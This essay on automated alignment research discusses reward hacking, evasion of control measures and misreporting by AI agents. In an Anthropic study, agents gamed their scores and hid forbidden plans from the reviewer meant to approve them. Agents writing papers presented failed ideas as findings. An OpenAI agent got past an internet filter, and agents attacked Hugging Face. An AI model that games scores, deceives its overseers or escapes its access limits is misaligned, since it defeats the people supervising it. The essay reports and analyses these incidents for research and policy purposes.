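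The reply depends on how heavily capabilities research also relies on judgement that nobody can score. If it relies on such judgement heavily, an AI that learns good judgement for alignment will also use it to build better models. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a known score.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check. AI systems could do a huge amount of it, and people could use the results to help automate the more conceptual research safely. He thinks this has a real chance of working. Starting there is a sensible precaution because people can catch the mistakes. However, alignment research that can be checked with a score is also the kind most like capabilities research, so it is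 the hardest to classify as safety or capabilities work.

### Anthropic's ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of the kind of work Carlsmith would start with. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in a small open model, one at a time. The faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. Anthropic also issued the study under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which describes it less well.

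Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

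A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark has closed 0.75 of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.545. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every fault. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

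For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each could spend up to eight hours. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents, which cost about $4 an hour to run, beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their performance.

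The humans submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents scored about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. If the humans had seen those results, they could have tried gentler versions. Picking the best of many scores also tends to overstate how good the best method is. If 150 methods are equally good and random error typically shifts each score by 3 points, the top score will be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

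Anthropic repeats that caution in its announcement but leads with a more flattering figure. It says that automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Further down, Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

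The study's check on general abilities rejects a method if it makes the model clearly worse at knowledge questions, maths or following instructions, but not if it makes the model better at them. The check therefore can't show that the work meets Hendrycks and Mazeika's cautious rule against capability gains. The larger capabilities externality may come from the agents rather than from the models they train. Anthropic released the code that organises the agents' work so that others could use it on their own models. Someone could start building an automated capabilities researcher by replacing the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks.

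In a test closer to the real plan, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the comparison used the Petri score, which Sonnet was trying to raise. The two models were also only two points apart on the capabilities index that the study used, so the result provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger system.

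The winning method needed about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with two published training recipes that used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million human or automated preference judgements, about 125 and 580 times as many. The announcement instead says the method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's own alignment procedure. Outsiders can check only the comparison with the published recipes.

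Training an automated researcher to seek a high score can give it something like a secondary interest, even though it has no financial stake. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier result, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that had to approve it. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the monitor was, like the agents, a copy of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says the monitor caught most of the cheating only if the agents still tend to reveal plans to cheat in their reasoning.

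### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues, most of whom work outside the AI companies, gave the same model a task with no score to raise. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting data that differ from what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a computing budget to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. People who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

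The reviewers rejected both papers. The persona paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped those ideas when they failed, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

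Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the work, had spent months on their own answers, and had co-authored the test. Researchers may also prefer to find that machines can't replace them. However, a second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, and the AI reviewers the agents consulted raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and asked other experts to judge the work for themselves, although they are withholding some material on the unpublished paper for now.

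The two studies are largely consistent. Opus 4.8 did well when a program could score each attempt within an hour, and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. This supports Bowkis and colleagues' concern about vague tasks. It fits less well with the argument that diverging skills make automated alignment research safe to pursue, because the skill that developed first is the one that capabilities researchers can use immediately.

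The errors in these two papers were easy for an expert to see. An agent that writes a convincing paper with a subtle flaw is more dangerous, and a reliable AI reviewer would help with that. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research could also drive fast progress if developers used it to train agents by reinforcement learning. A team that built such a reviewer to check alignment research could therefore also supply the score that developers lack for training agents to do capabilities research. Nobody yet knows whether today's AI reviewers are that reliable. They rejected nearly everything the agents sent them, but that doesn't show they can tell good papers from bad, since a reviewer that rejects every paper would get a similar result.

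### Companies that rate their own automation

Readers of both studies can see the task and how it was marked. The labs' reports of AI's share of their own research are harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervise the work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

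If Claude rates Claude too generously, the true figure is below 26 per cent. A rater that was equally generous in both months would still show correctly whether the figure rose, but a change of rater between them could account for some of the rise. It is also unclear whether a high or low figure would benefit Anthropic. A high figure impresses investors but gives regulators a reason to act, and Amodei himself cited AI's growing role in building AI as a reason to slow down. Anthropic could test the ratings by having outsiders rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings. The 26 per cent covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Claude was mostly making models safer or more powerful.

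OpenAI relies on its own measurements too. In *Research acceleration* (2026) it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. In July OpenAI had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. This was one of the clearest signs that AI was speeding up AI research, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention it.

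Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's experiment on open models because the code and benchmarks are public, and other researchers can provide unpublished questions for tests like Kirgis's. Neither shows what Claude does inside Anthropic each day. The public depends on evaluators such as METR for that information, and they work there by agreement with the company.

### What stopped in 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused what it called deployment-focused reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It announced this on 18 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks) for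 several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This could mean that it paused all training or only training with tools, and the press took it to mean that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

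| Pause | What stopped | What decided it | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for deployment | The purpose of the training | After two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | The risk of the work | Training environments paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools, for the most capable models | The model's ability and its use of tools | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
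| Anthropic, November | Main training of the next model | The stage of development | January at the earliest |

None of these rules exempted work because it was safety research. Anthropic's August pause and OpenAI's September pause both stopped evaluations, which normally count as safety work. This is some evidence that labs won't protect work just because they call it safety, at least in an emergency. It also suggests the two companies were mainly trying to stop their agents from attacking anyone else.

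A project like Chen's trains models by having agents write code and search the web, so OpenAI's September rule would probably have stopped it if the agents ran on one of the company's most capable models. The effect of the August rule would have depended on how the team described the project's purpose. Teaching a model not to deceive people counts as research if the aim is to compare methods, but as preparation for deployment if the company means to release the model, and the team might not have decided yet.

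Anthropic's November delay left smaller research projects running, as Amodei acknowledged. The roughly 150 methods that Chen's agents scored for one fault together needed only about 75 hours of training on a single chip. Agents could do many times that much work during a six-week delay without touching the main training run. They could find ways to make the next model more honest or better at programming, and either effort would look like a small research project. No public evidence shows that a team relabelled its work to escape any of these pauses. But Amodei wants to use a pause to give safety research time to catch up, and that works only if somebody can tell safety work from capabilities work.

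### Reserving compute for safety

Some people would go further and guarantee safety research a share of each lab's computing power, or compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from. He imagines a lab that uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for serving customers. With that split, the lab takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms the best human experts.

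If a lab takes compute for safety research from its customers, capability research stays on schedule and customers get less service. If it takes the compute from capability research, new abilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays any benefits of the finished system. Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they will get most of the spare compute once the capability research is finished. In his main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the result illustrates the model's behaviour and is not a forecast.

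Gan allows for safety work that also advances capabilities in his model, but he assumes the regulator knows which compute goes to safety and which to capabilities. He notes that, in practice, outsiders can fairly easily see how much compute a lab has, and cloud providers can tell training from everyday use, but safety research is harder to tell from capability research. He also cites Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and other uses.

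A quota for safety research would give labs more reason to label capability work as safety. Suppose a regulator raises the safety share of compute in Gan's example from 5 to 15 per cent, and the lab takes the extra 10 points from capability research, which falls from 50 to 40. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it drops to √(40/50), or 89 per cent of its previous level. Because the lab's total compute keeps growing, the final system arrives about 1.3 months late. The lab could instead take a capability project that already uses 10 per cent of its compute and call it automated alignment research, which would meet the quota without any delay.

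That saving is nearly as long as Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model. Calling the project safety research might have improved the lab's reputation and helped it recruit even without a quota, but under a quota the label also gives the lab more than a month's lead over rivals. A system that does research for the lab will probably do some alignment research, so the staff only have to be a little generous in estimating how much.

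The regulator would also misjudge the danger. It would see reported safety research triple and expect the risk to fall, even though the lab was doing the same work it had already planned.

A quota that counted only published work would be harder to game, because other researchers could dispute whether a project belonged in it. Gan cites an AI Futures Project proposal for a minimum share of compute to go to transparent safety research, which is close to what Marks wants. Publication would also let rivals use any capability gain the work contained.
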